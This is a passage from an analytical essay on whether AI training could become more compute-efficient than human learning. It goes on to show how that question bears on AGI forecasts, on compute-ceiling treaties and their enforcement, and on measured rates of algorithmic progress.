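Nobody has measured this share for a brain. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best balance may be completely different for brains than for language models, and their range for this item goes down to a factor of 10. Since the brain could already be close to the right balance, the range should arguably go down to 1. The other six items would still multiply to between about 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

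Biology gives some reason to think that the brain has too many synapses for the amount of experience it gets. Animals can't live for thousands of years to gather more experience, so evolution may have had to add synapses to compensate. But the brain uses about a quarter of the body's energy at rest, which creates strong selection pressure to remove synapses that do little good. A developer who wanted to use a smaller network would also need more data. In the Chinchilla calculation, the smaller network needs more than eight times as many data points as a person gets, or about 270 years of experience.

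### Added capability and removed compute

With better software, a developer can get a more capable system from the same compute, or the same capability from less compute. Davidson and Houlden state that their 4 to 10 OOMs measure added capability at a fixed amount of training compute. A limit on how far training requirements can fall applies instead to how much compute a developer can remove while still reaching human-level competence.

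Suppose the best possible software is 4 orders of magnitude better than the brain in their sense. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP would then be as capable as one trained with brain-like methods and 10^28 FLOP, and far more capable than any human. It doesn't follow that a developer could train a human-level system with 10^20 FLOP, which a brain performs in about 28 hours.

At the upper end, this reading becomes absurd. Removing 10 orders of magnitude from 10^24 FLOP would leave 10^14, which is what the brain uses in a tenth of a second. A language model with 10^12 parameters uses that much to read about 50 tokens. Davidson and Houlden think the possible reduction in compute could be much smaller than the possible increase in capability, because compute can only fall so far. They point out that nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

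A simple formula shows how the two measures can come apart. Suppose that training has a fixed part F, which no software can reduce, and a variable part V, which better software divides by a factor k:

training compute = F + V ÷ k

If F is 10^23 FLOP and V is 9 × 10^23, the total starts at 10^24. Increasing k to a million would cut the total to almost exactly 10^23, a saving of only 1 OOM. But if a developer kept using 10^24 FLOP, 9 × 10^23 would still be available for the variable part, and each of those FLOP would achieve a million times as much, adding about 6 OOMs' worth of capability.

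The measures are still connected. Suppose a machine could use 10^24 FLOP to become more capable than a person. If it improved steadily during training, it would have passed the human level before the end, and its developer could have stopped there and used less than 10^24 FLOP. Any real gain in capability would therefore refute the claim that nothing can learn with less computation than the brain, but we couldn't tell from the size of the gain how much less computation would be enough.

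Forethought adds 5 orders of magnitude for matching human learning to another 4 to 10 for gains beyond it, for a total of 9 to 15. The first number compares the compute that two learners need for similar competence, and the second measures extra capability. The sum may help estimate how powerful AI could become, but a forecaster shouldn't subtract it from the size of a training run.

The distinction also matters for evidence from the past. Davidson and Houlden mention one reason to doubt their own estimates: Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs over three years, and found no clear examples of much larger gains. A reader pointed out that this measures removed compute, and Davidson agreed that it is therefore weaker evidence against a large gain in capability. He suggested measuring added capability by training the best possible model today with as much compute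 as GPT-3 used, then estimating how much compute the methods of GPT-3's time would have needed to produce an equally good model. He didn't know of anyone who had done this.

### How much of childhood evolution has already optimised

One reader of Forethought's estimates objected that they concentrate on the wrong years. The reader argued that people do much of their most valuable learning in their first two years, when they build a basic model of the world. Infants have been doing this for a very long time, and young chimpanzees learn in much the same way, so evolution has probably made the process close to optimal. School is recent and may be very inefficient, but improving it would have little effect on the total learning a person needs.

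Davidson asked in reply whether the reader would accept that learning from age five or six on could become orders of magnitude more efficient. He added that the objection didn't address the balance between synapses and data. The reader agreed that learning at around age ten is presumably far from optimal. Another participant doubted that humans and chimpanzees are so similar and thought that the most valuable learning happens later, between ages two and seven and again from 13 to 25.

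If the objection were right, it would limit how much computation a machine could save, and the formula above gives the size of that limit. A brain does about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in two years (about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds). If no machine could shorten that stage, F would be 6 × 10^22, and the lifetime total would fall by a factor of only 16, or 1.2 OOMs, even if learning after that stage took no computation. That is much less than 4 OOMs, but the minimum would still be well below the human lifetime figure.

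The computation used in the first two years is probably not a fixed requirement. Natural selection could improve early learning only within the limits of neurons, and it favoured infants who survived, not necessarily those who learned with the fewest operations. An algorithm that neurons can't run might need fewer operations. Davidson's reply also has a weakness, because his point about synapses and data relies on the Chinchilla comparison, the least secure part of the list.

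### Whether physics sets a minimum

The brain appears to be nearly 6 OOMs less energy-efficient than the physical limit for conventional computers. Some people argue that it is close to the limit, which would seem to leave machines little room to beat it. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and according to Forethought, it allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If a low-precision FLOP involves about ten erasures, no conventional computer could exceed 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule.

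Those who think the brain is close to optimal dispute such comparisons and point to evidence that living cells waste very little energy in their basic chemical operations. But even perfect energy efficiency would not settle how much computation learning requires, because Landauer's limit applies to the energy used by each operation, whereas the human lifetime figure counts operations. Two circuits could add the same pair of numbers, one with 100,000 logic gates and the other with 100 million. Even if every gate in both used the least energy that physics allows, the second circuit would do a thousand times as much work as it needed to.

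Any minimum on the number of operations would have to come from the learning task itself. At the very least, a learner has to set each of its connections once, which takes about 10^14 operations for a network with as many connections as the brain has synapses. This crude minimum is 10 orders of magnitude below the human lifetime figure of 10^24. Real learning surely needs far more than 10^14 operations, but no known result places the minimum anywhere near 10^24.

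## How the limit works in forecasts and in rules on computing power

Forecasters have to decide how far training requirements can fall, even though they don't know the minimum. Cotra allowed them to fall by 2 to 5 orders of magnitude. Lawmakers face a related problem when they regulate training runs above a fixed size, because better methods let developers train more capable models below that size.

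### Cotra's limits and halving times

Cotra assumed that better methods would halve each anchor's compute requirement every few years, up to a limit. The table gives her median estimates, rounded. Her three neural-network anchors differ in the length of the tasks the model must learn to plan for, from seconds to years.

| Anchor | Requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Room for improvement | Requirement in 2100 (FLOP) |
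|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 10^26 |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 3 × 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 3 × 10^31 |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 10^36 |

The lifetime anchor starts at 10^28 here. This is ten times what her inefficiency factor of 1,000 gives, probably because she had lowered the probability she assigned to amounts of computation that companies could already afford.

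Even the lowest requirement in 2100 is 100 times the human lifetime figure. Her median estimates therefore imply that eighty years of research would not produce a machine that learns as efficiently as a brain. Her distributions were wide, though, so she left some probability for much lower requirements.

The limits make sense only as guesses about what researchers will achieve by 2100. If a brain learns with the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP, a requirement of 10^41 FLOP could in principle fall by at least 17 orders of magnitude, but Cotra allowed for a fall of only 5.

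She gave several reasons for her halving times, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes them at length. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. An older survey of six other areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

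Cotra chose longer times because those studies measured progress on narrow tasks that had clear scores and that researchers could work on directly. Nobody could work directly on transformative AI, since no such system existed. She also thought halving its requirement might take separate advances in vision, language and control of movement. She expected many readers to choose different numbers, and said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

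All of these are reasons to expect slow progress, and none explains why it should stop after 2 to 5 OOMs.

### When a limit changes the date

Suppose that training transformative AI would take 10^30 FLOP with today's methods and that the richest developer can afford 10^27. The gap is 3 OOMs. It closes as the developer buys more compute and as better methods lower the requirement. If affordable compute grows by c OOMs a year and the requirement falls by a OOMs a year, then

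years until the two meet = 3 ÷ (c + a)

A limit of L OOMs makes no difference unless the requirement reaches it before the two meet. In that case only extra compute can close the rest of the gap, and

years until the two meet = (3 − L) ÷ c

The table uses two rates of algorithmic progress. At the slow rate, the requirement halves every three years, and at the fast rate, it falls to a third every year. Affordable compute either grows 3.6-fold a year, as it has recently, or doubles every three years, which is roughly the growth that falling chip prices would allow if budgets stopped growing.

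| Growth in affordable compute | Algorithmic progress | Limit of 2 OOMs | Limit of 6 OOMs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | slow | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 3.6-fold a year | fast | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Twofold every three years | slow | 15 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| Twofold every three years | fast | 10 years | 5.2 years | 5.2 years |

A limit of 2 OOMs, counted from the start of 2027, changes the answer only in the last row, where it moves the date from 2032 to 2037. In the other rows, the requirement meets affordable compute before it has fallen by 2 OOMs, so only the rates matter.

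A limit of 6 OOMs would keep the requirement from falling below 10^24 FLOP, the human lifetime figure. This doesn't change the table, because a developer with 10^27 FLOP available doesn't need brain-level efficiency. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on whether machines can beat the brain, though that would matter to a developer with less than 10^24 FLOP.

Limits matter more when the gap is large. If the requirement were 10^38 FLOP, as in Cotra's anchor for long tasks, the gap would be 11 OOMs. With fast progress and compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the gap would take 10.6 years to close without a limit and 16.2 years with a limit of 2 OOMs.

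They also matter more when compute grows slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow because bigger investments depend on things that take years to build. A developer can rent chips almost immediately, but a new chip factory takes four to five years to build.

### Why the date of 2050 was too late

In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander based his verdict on a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's later version of the model with data from Epoch AI, and most of his criticisms apply to Cotra's version too.

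Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they left out the growing length of training runs and assumed algorithmic progress of 30 percent a year, when it was 200 percent, or threefold.

The forecast assumed growth of 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, but the data showed 1.03. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference. Alexander says the forecast had to cover 12 orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 years at the observed rate. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

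Alexander's explanation is that Cotra relied on an easy task. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for matching AlexNet, while the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room to improve.

Anyone who corrects the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model also has to reconsider her limits on it, because changing only the rate would amount to predicting that progress is about to stop. At her halving times, steady progress would have reached these limits between about 2040 and 2053, so they had little effect before her median date. If efficiency instead improves threefold a year, the anchors with room for two orders of magnitude of improvement would have reached their limits in 2024, and even the evolution anchor would reach its limit in 2030.

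The retrospective credits two earlier critics with noticing part of the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected faster progress than Cotra did, and objected that she had entered the rate as a single number instead of a range, which made the forecast overconfident. Cotra had given less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

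Other critics think Alexander is too generous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had argued in reply to Cotra that nobody could estimate the compute requirement from biology, and that researchers might find a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant. Critics who agree with him say that correcting one number doesn't fix the method. They argue that the evolution anchor, which consists almost entirely of computation in the nervous systems of tiny worms, has so little connection to how AI works that it should cast doubt on the process that produced it. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

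Alexander and his critics also disagree about reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. Alexander treats these as a modest change that Cotra's model wasn't designed to measure. His critics attribute much of the recent acceleration to them and see them as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. One defender of Cotra replies that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training compute.

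Crox's calculation shows that the rate had a large effect on the model's date. It does not show that the corrected model is right, because its date of 2030 matches what many people now expect, not a known outcome. At least one forecaster got a date near 2030 by entering his own estimates in Cotra's original spreadsheet, so the model can produce very different dates depending on whose estimates are used.

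Later forecasters kept the same structure but estimated the compute requirement differently. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also combines investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement. It estimates the requirement from the measured relationship between a model's size, data and performance, without a biological anchor.

### Whether a fixed ceiling can last

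A limit on algorithmic progress has its greatest effect when compute stops growing. In the earlier example, a developer held at 10^27 FLOP would have to close the whole gap of 3 OOMs through better methods. That would take about 30 years at the slow rate and 6 years at the fast one, but with a limit of 2 OOMs, the developer would never close the gap.

A government could set a ceiling, a legal maximum on the compute used in any training run. Some opponents of a long pause in AI development use the human lifetime figure to argue that no fixed ceiling would work forever. If 10^24 FLOP is eventually enough to train human-level AI, any ceiling above that amount will eventually allow it. A run of that size cost only about $1 million in 2023, and chips keep getting cheaper. These opponents conclude that a pause lasting many decades would require strict control of research everywhere, perhaps by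 a world government with the powers of a police state.

The first part of this argument assumes only that machines can match the brain's efficiency, not that they can exceed it. It doesn't establish how long a ceiling would last. Even at the fast rate, a fall of six orders of magnitude would take about 13 years, a delay that some supporters of a pause would consider worthwhile.

The argument also depends on how high the ceiling is set, and proposals vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds from the European Union's AI Act, an executive order by President Biden that his successor revoked, and several proposed agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists others, including one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The strictest recent plan with a full treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial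 Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Compared with the human lifetime figure |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 3 OOMs below |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 1 OOM below |
| Trager and others | 10^24 | equal |
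| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | equal |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10^25 | 1 OOM above |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | 1 OOM above |
| Biden's executive order | 10^26 | 2 OOMs above |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 3 OOMs above |

The EU and US thresholds trigger duties such as reporting and do not ban larger training runs. But they have the same problem, because a developer with better methods could train an equally capable model below the threshold.

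Estimates of the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 10^24. If the central estimate is right, AI that learned as efficiently as people could reach human-level ability under any ceiling above 10^24 FLOP. To do so under a ceiling of 10^23, it would have to learn more efficiently than people. Miotti and Wasil's threshold is the only one below the whole range.

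Scher and colleagues set their ceiling at 10^24 FLOP because that was slightly below what the best openly available models had used by mid-2025, and they wanted a margin for future progress. They did not base it on the brain. Their treaty would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, and would require approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which led backslashN to worry that agreements on computing power may already be too late. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms, assuming that governments monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, a hidden project is easier to run. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If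 Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP.

A limit on training compute misses some ways to make a model more capable, even if training methods don't improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can let a model reason for longer or train it on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also adapt an existing model with less than 1 percent of the compute used in its original training.

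### Lowering the ceiling

An agreement could lower its cap on computing power as training methods improve. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Changing the compute threshold is much easier than enforcing it. The draft treaty requires owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink just as fast, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years.

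Progress could be faster than that. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the annual reduction in compute ranging from threefold to 60-fold. At the 60-fold rate, the permitted cluster would shrink to a single chip in eight months. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, warns that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

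Inspectors would struggle long before then. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring the chips that inspectors already control, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the ceiling falls, since only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Finding hidden chips gets harder because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. Satellites can reliably spot a facility that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the owners of the other 4.5 million are less certain.

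How long this kind of enforcement could work depends heavily on whether AI training can become more efficient than human learning. Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip performance imply that one H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in practice, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If reaching human-level competence takes at least 10^24 FLOP, a single H100 would need about 32 years, as long as a person takes. A ban on large unmonitored clusters could then work for a long time, though faster chips would gradually weaken it. If 10^21 FLOP were enough, the same chip could reach that level in about 12 days.

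### Restricting research

Governments could also try to slow the progress that makes a ceiling ineffective. Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes general AI systems more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Under their proposal, developers of medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Governments already restrict some nuclear and chemical weapons research in similar ways.

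They call these restrictions regrettable but give several reasons for them. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. Sudden advances could weaken the agreement with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer design cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach unlike today's neural networks that needs far less compute. The human brain is some evidence that this is possible, because it learns without the standard method for training neural networks.

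Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He thinks these could be enforced, partly because relatively few people can advance the most capable systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. But a country might refuse to let inspectors into secret government programmes, and AI systems that could do the research themselves would make rules aimed at people much less effective.

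Opponents of a long pause argue that algorithmic research needs little equipment and spreads through published papers, so stopping it would mean policing ordinary scientific speech. Scher and colleagues hope to keep a ban on this research narrow, but if small groups can make most of the important discoveries, as the opponents claim, even a narrow ban would have to cover many people.

### Whether a ceiling would also slow research

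Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a ceiling on compute might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used in their published experiments on each one.

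The 36 improvements Barnett studied often took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A quarter of the improvements took a negligible number of operations, although some of these needed many chips for a short time. Barnett found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. He concluded that capping compute would probably not, by itself, slow progress dramatically.

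His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true amounts of compute were higher. But researchers with less compute would presumably have used it more carefully. The compute behind new improvements was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a ceiling near that level might slow research.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from switching from an older network design to the transformer and from better balancing a model's size with its training data. Both changes save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. The compute in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that looks like a steady stream of discoveries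 may have come from using a few discoveries at ever larger scale.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) similarly assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. This assumption excludes the possibility that better software alone could keep progress going, which supporters of a ceiling have most reason to worry about. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some improvements work at any scale, and concludes that researchers could keep making models better even if the total supply of compute stopped growing.

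These findings are compatible, because an idea can take little compute to discover and still save little until someone uses it in a very large run. Under a ceiling, researchers could keep making such discoveries, but developers would benefit less from them. A ceiling would therefore probably last longer than the recent threefold annual rate suggests, though nobody has measured how much longer. Improvements that work at any scale would still reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model.

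## The pace of algorithmic progress so far, and the case for a sudden jump

Estimates of how quickly better methods and data reduce training compute range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. At 1.7-fold a year, cutting training compute from 10^28 FLOP to the human lifetime figure of 10^24 would take about 17 years. At 60-fold, it would take just over two. The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Some people doubt that any of these trends leads towards the brain's way of learning, and expect a new kind of algorithm to close the gap suddenly.

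### Measured rates

The cleanest way to measure algorithmic progress is to compare the FLOP needed to train old and new systems to the same standard. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found a 44-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The measurement is reliable but covers only one task. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later attributed about 45 percent of the progress in image classification to better algorithms and the same share to growth in compute.

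Retraining hundreds of language models would be very expensive, so researchers infer the rate of algorithmic progress from published results. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell by a factor of about 3 each year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill of MIT objected that this could bias the result, for example if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

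Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more broadly. A single benchmark can't compare models over many years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. The team therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. The best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

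To find out how much of that gain came from software, the team assumed that

C = k × log10(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from ten times as much compute, and b is the quality of the model's software. They estimated k from 12 of Meta's Llama models, comparing models within the same family. The second formula then gives the annual saving:

OOMs saved per year = (annual gain in C ÷ k) − annual growth in compute, in OOMs

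The main estimate of algorithmic progress was about sixfold a year, with a confidence interval of 2- to 50-fold. The interval is wide mainly because k is uncertain. If training compute grows fourfold a year and k is a fifth smaller than estimated, the result rises from sixfold to 13-fold. Two other ways of analysing the data gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

An even higher estimate comes from MIRI, the institute that proposed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) compared models released between 2023 and 2025 using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, he fitted a trend to the successive records for the least training compute used to reach that level. In the median trend, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data showed a fall of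 about 60-fold a year.

The individual lines ranged from twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. The 30,000-fold line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3 came out, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that methods didn't improve that much in a week. His overall estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

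Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the sixfold estimate, objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model drove Scher's results. Both had been trained with a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily improve on them. Scher repeated the analysis without those two models. The average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim.

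Shah still thinks the estimate is too high. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and some test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason for longer before answering, which saves training compute but makes them more expensive to use. But the two disagree less than their exchange suggests. Scher forecast that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall 20-fold by September 2026, and Shah forecast about 13-fold.

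### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's estimate is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much new methods add to the capability of the best models developers can train, beyond what extra compute adds. To measure frontier progress directly, someone would have to train a huge model with old methods and compare it with today's best. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

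Catching up is often easier than leading because developers can use the leading model to train their own. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it doesn't by itself allow a developer to surpass the best existing model with the same compute. Followers also know that the capability is possible, and sometimes how the leader achieved it.

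Until an AI can do everything a skilled person can, developers have no complete model to copy, so the frontier rate largely determines when the first such system will arrive. The catch-up rate determines how soon developers could then train an equally capable system with 10^24 FLOP. If the first system takes 10^28 FLOP and the requirement then falls 16-fold a year, it would reach 10^24 in about three years. Much of the later system's efficiency might come from learning from the first, but children also learn from teachers.

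There is less evidence about the frontier rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as in the previous two years. The index measures capability, not the compute saved by better methods. A comparison between two OpenAI models gives a lower figure for catch-up progress than Scher's. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates an improvement of two- to fivefold a year, based on the usual relationship between compute and scores on that test.

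### How long the gap would take to close

At a constant annual rate, the time needed to close a gap is

years = gap in OOMs ÷ log10(annual reduction factor)

| Annual reduction in compute | Basis for the rate | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's approximate assumption | 18 years | 35 years | 53 years |
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 9 years | 17 years | 26 years |
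| 3-fold | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 4 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| 6-fold | Combined benchmarks | 2.6 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 16-fold | Catching up, median | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | Catching up, weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |

Closing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take about three years longer with threefold algorithmic progress per year than with sixfold. With only 1.3-fold progress per year, it would take 27 years longer than with threefold.

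These times assume that a rate measured on one set of abilities also applies to human-level competence, which is uncertain because the abilities that improve fastest change from year to year. Suppose the compute needed to write fluent prose falls tenfold in one year, followed by the same drop for programming in the next year and for mathematics in the third. Multiplying the yearly estimates might suggest a thousandfold improvement in three years, although the compute needed for any one ability has fallen no more than tenfold. A human-level system would need all of these abilities, along with others that benchmarks barely test.

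The estimates also mostly omit compute used in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, because developers rarely publish it. Epoch AI's author guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year when all training compute is counted, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold, but says this guess might change from day to day.

The number of researchers and the compute available for experiments have grown rapidly, and algorithmic progress may slow if they stop growing. It may also speed up as AI takes over more of the research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests is already happening.

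### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The trend might also reflect larger training runs more than new ideas, because some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Suppose a new method needs C ÷ f(C) FLOP to match what an old method achieves with C. If f is always 2, the new method saves half the compute in every run. But f can grow with C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that is twice as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 times as efficient at 10^25.

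Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the improvements in a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they saved only about a third as much as multiplying the separate savings would predict.

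They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest standard of text prediction and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. They extrapolated to 2023, using the general trend in training compute for notable models and not the largest runs of that year, and got the following breakdown:

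352 (transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain, counted in orders of magnitude.

Josephson (2025) similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that combining three improvements that work at any scale made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient, whereas the transformer alone can make large runs 10 to 50 times as efficient.

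Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters, so they extrapolated across several orders of magnitude to get their figures for 2023. They also left out most improvements in data and everything after pretraining. Those omissions matter for recent progress. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more readily than larger runs do.

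Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that AI companies probably measure their own progress every few months. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows only 1.4-fold in three months, so the growing benefit of old ideas has little effect on these measurements. The problem is more serious for estimates that cover a decade.

Dependence on scale matters especially for the compute gap, because closing that gap means training with less compute. A method that saves a factor of 100 at 10^28 FLOP might save only a factor of 10 at 10^24. The effect may be modest, since 10^24 FLOP is still a large run, about ten times the size to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. But a developer can't assume that all the savings from the largest runs will carry over to smaller ones.

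### What has improved in language models

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes tries to work out what the progress consists of. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the better balance of model size and data, have reduced the compute needed for training by perhaps a factor of ten since 2018. That is about 30 percent a year, the same rate Cotra assumed for different reasons.

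He arrives at the factor of ten by adding up known improvements. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, are worth a factor of 2 or 3. Five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied add less than 1.5 between them, and Byrnes allows another factor of 2 for improvements they didn't test. Multiplying the upper figures gives

3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9

He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Developers have found ways for models to handle much longer inputs, which he considers important but can't quantify. They also adapt software to each new generation of chips. This can make a crude program 20 times as fast, but these gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Developers get better data from paid experts, careful filtering and the outputs of stronger models. Reinforcement learning has given models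 new abilities, such as long chains of reasoning, that he doesn't think can be measured as gains in efficiency.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

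6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the algorithm and the data reduce the number of FLOP, by a factor of 40 in this breakdown. Over seven years that is about 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as in image recognition. The breakdown shows that his account could fit the facts, but its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

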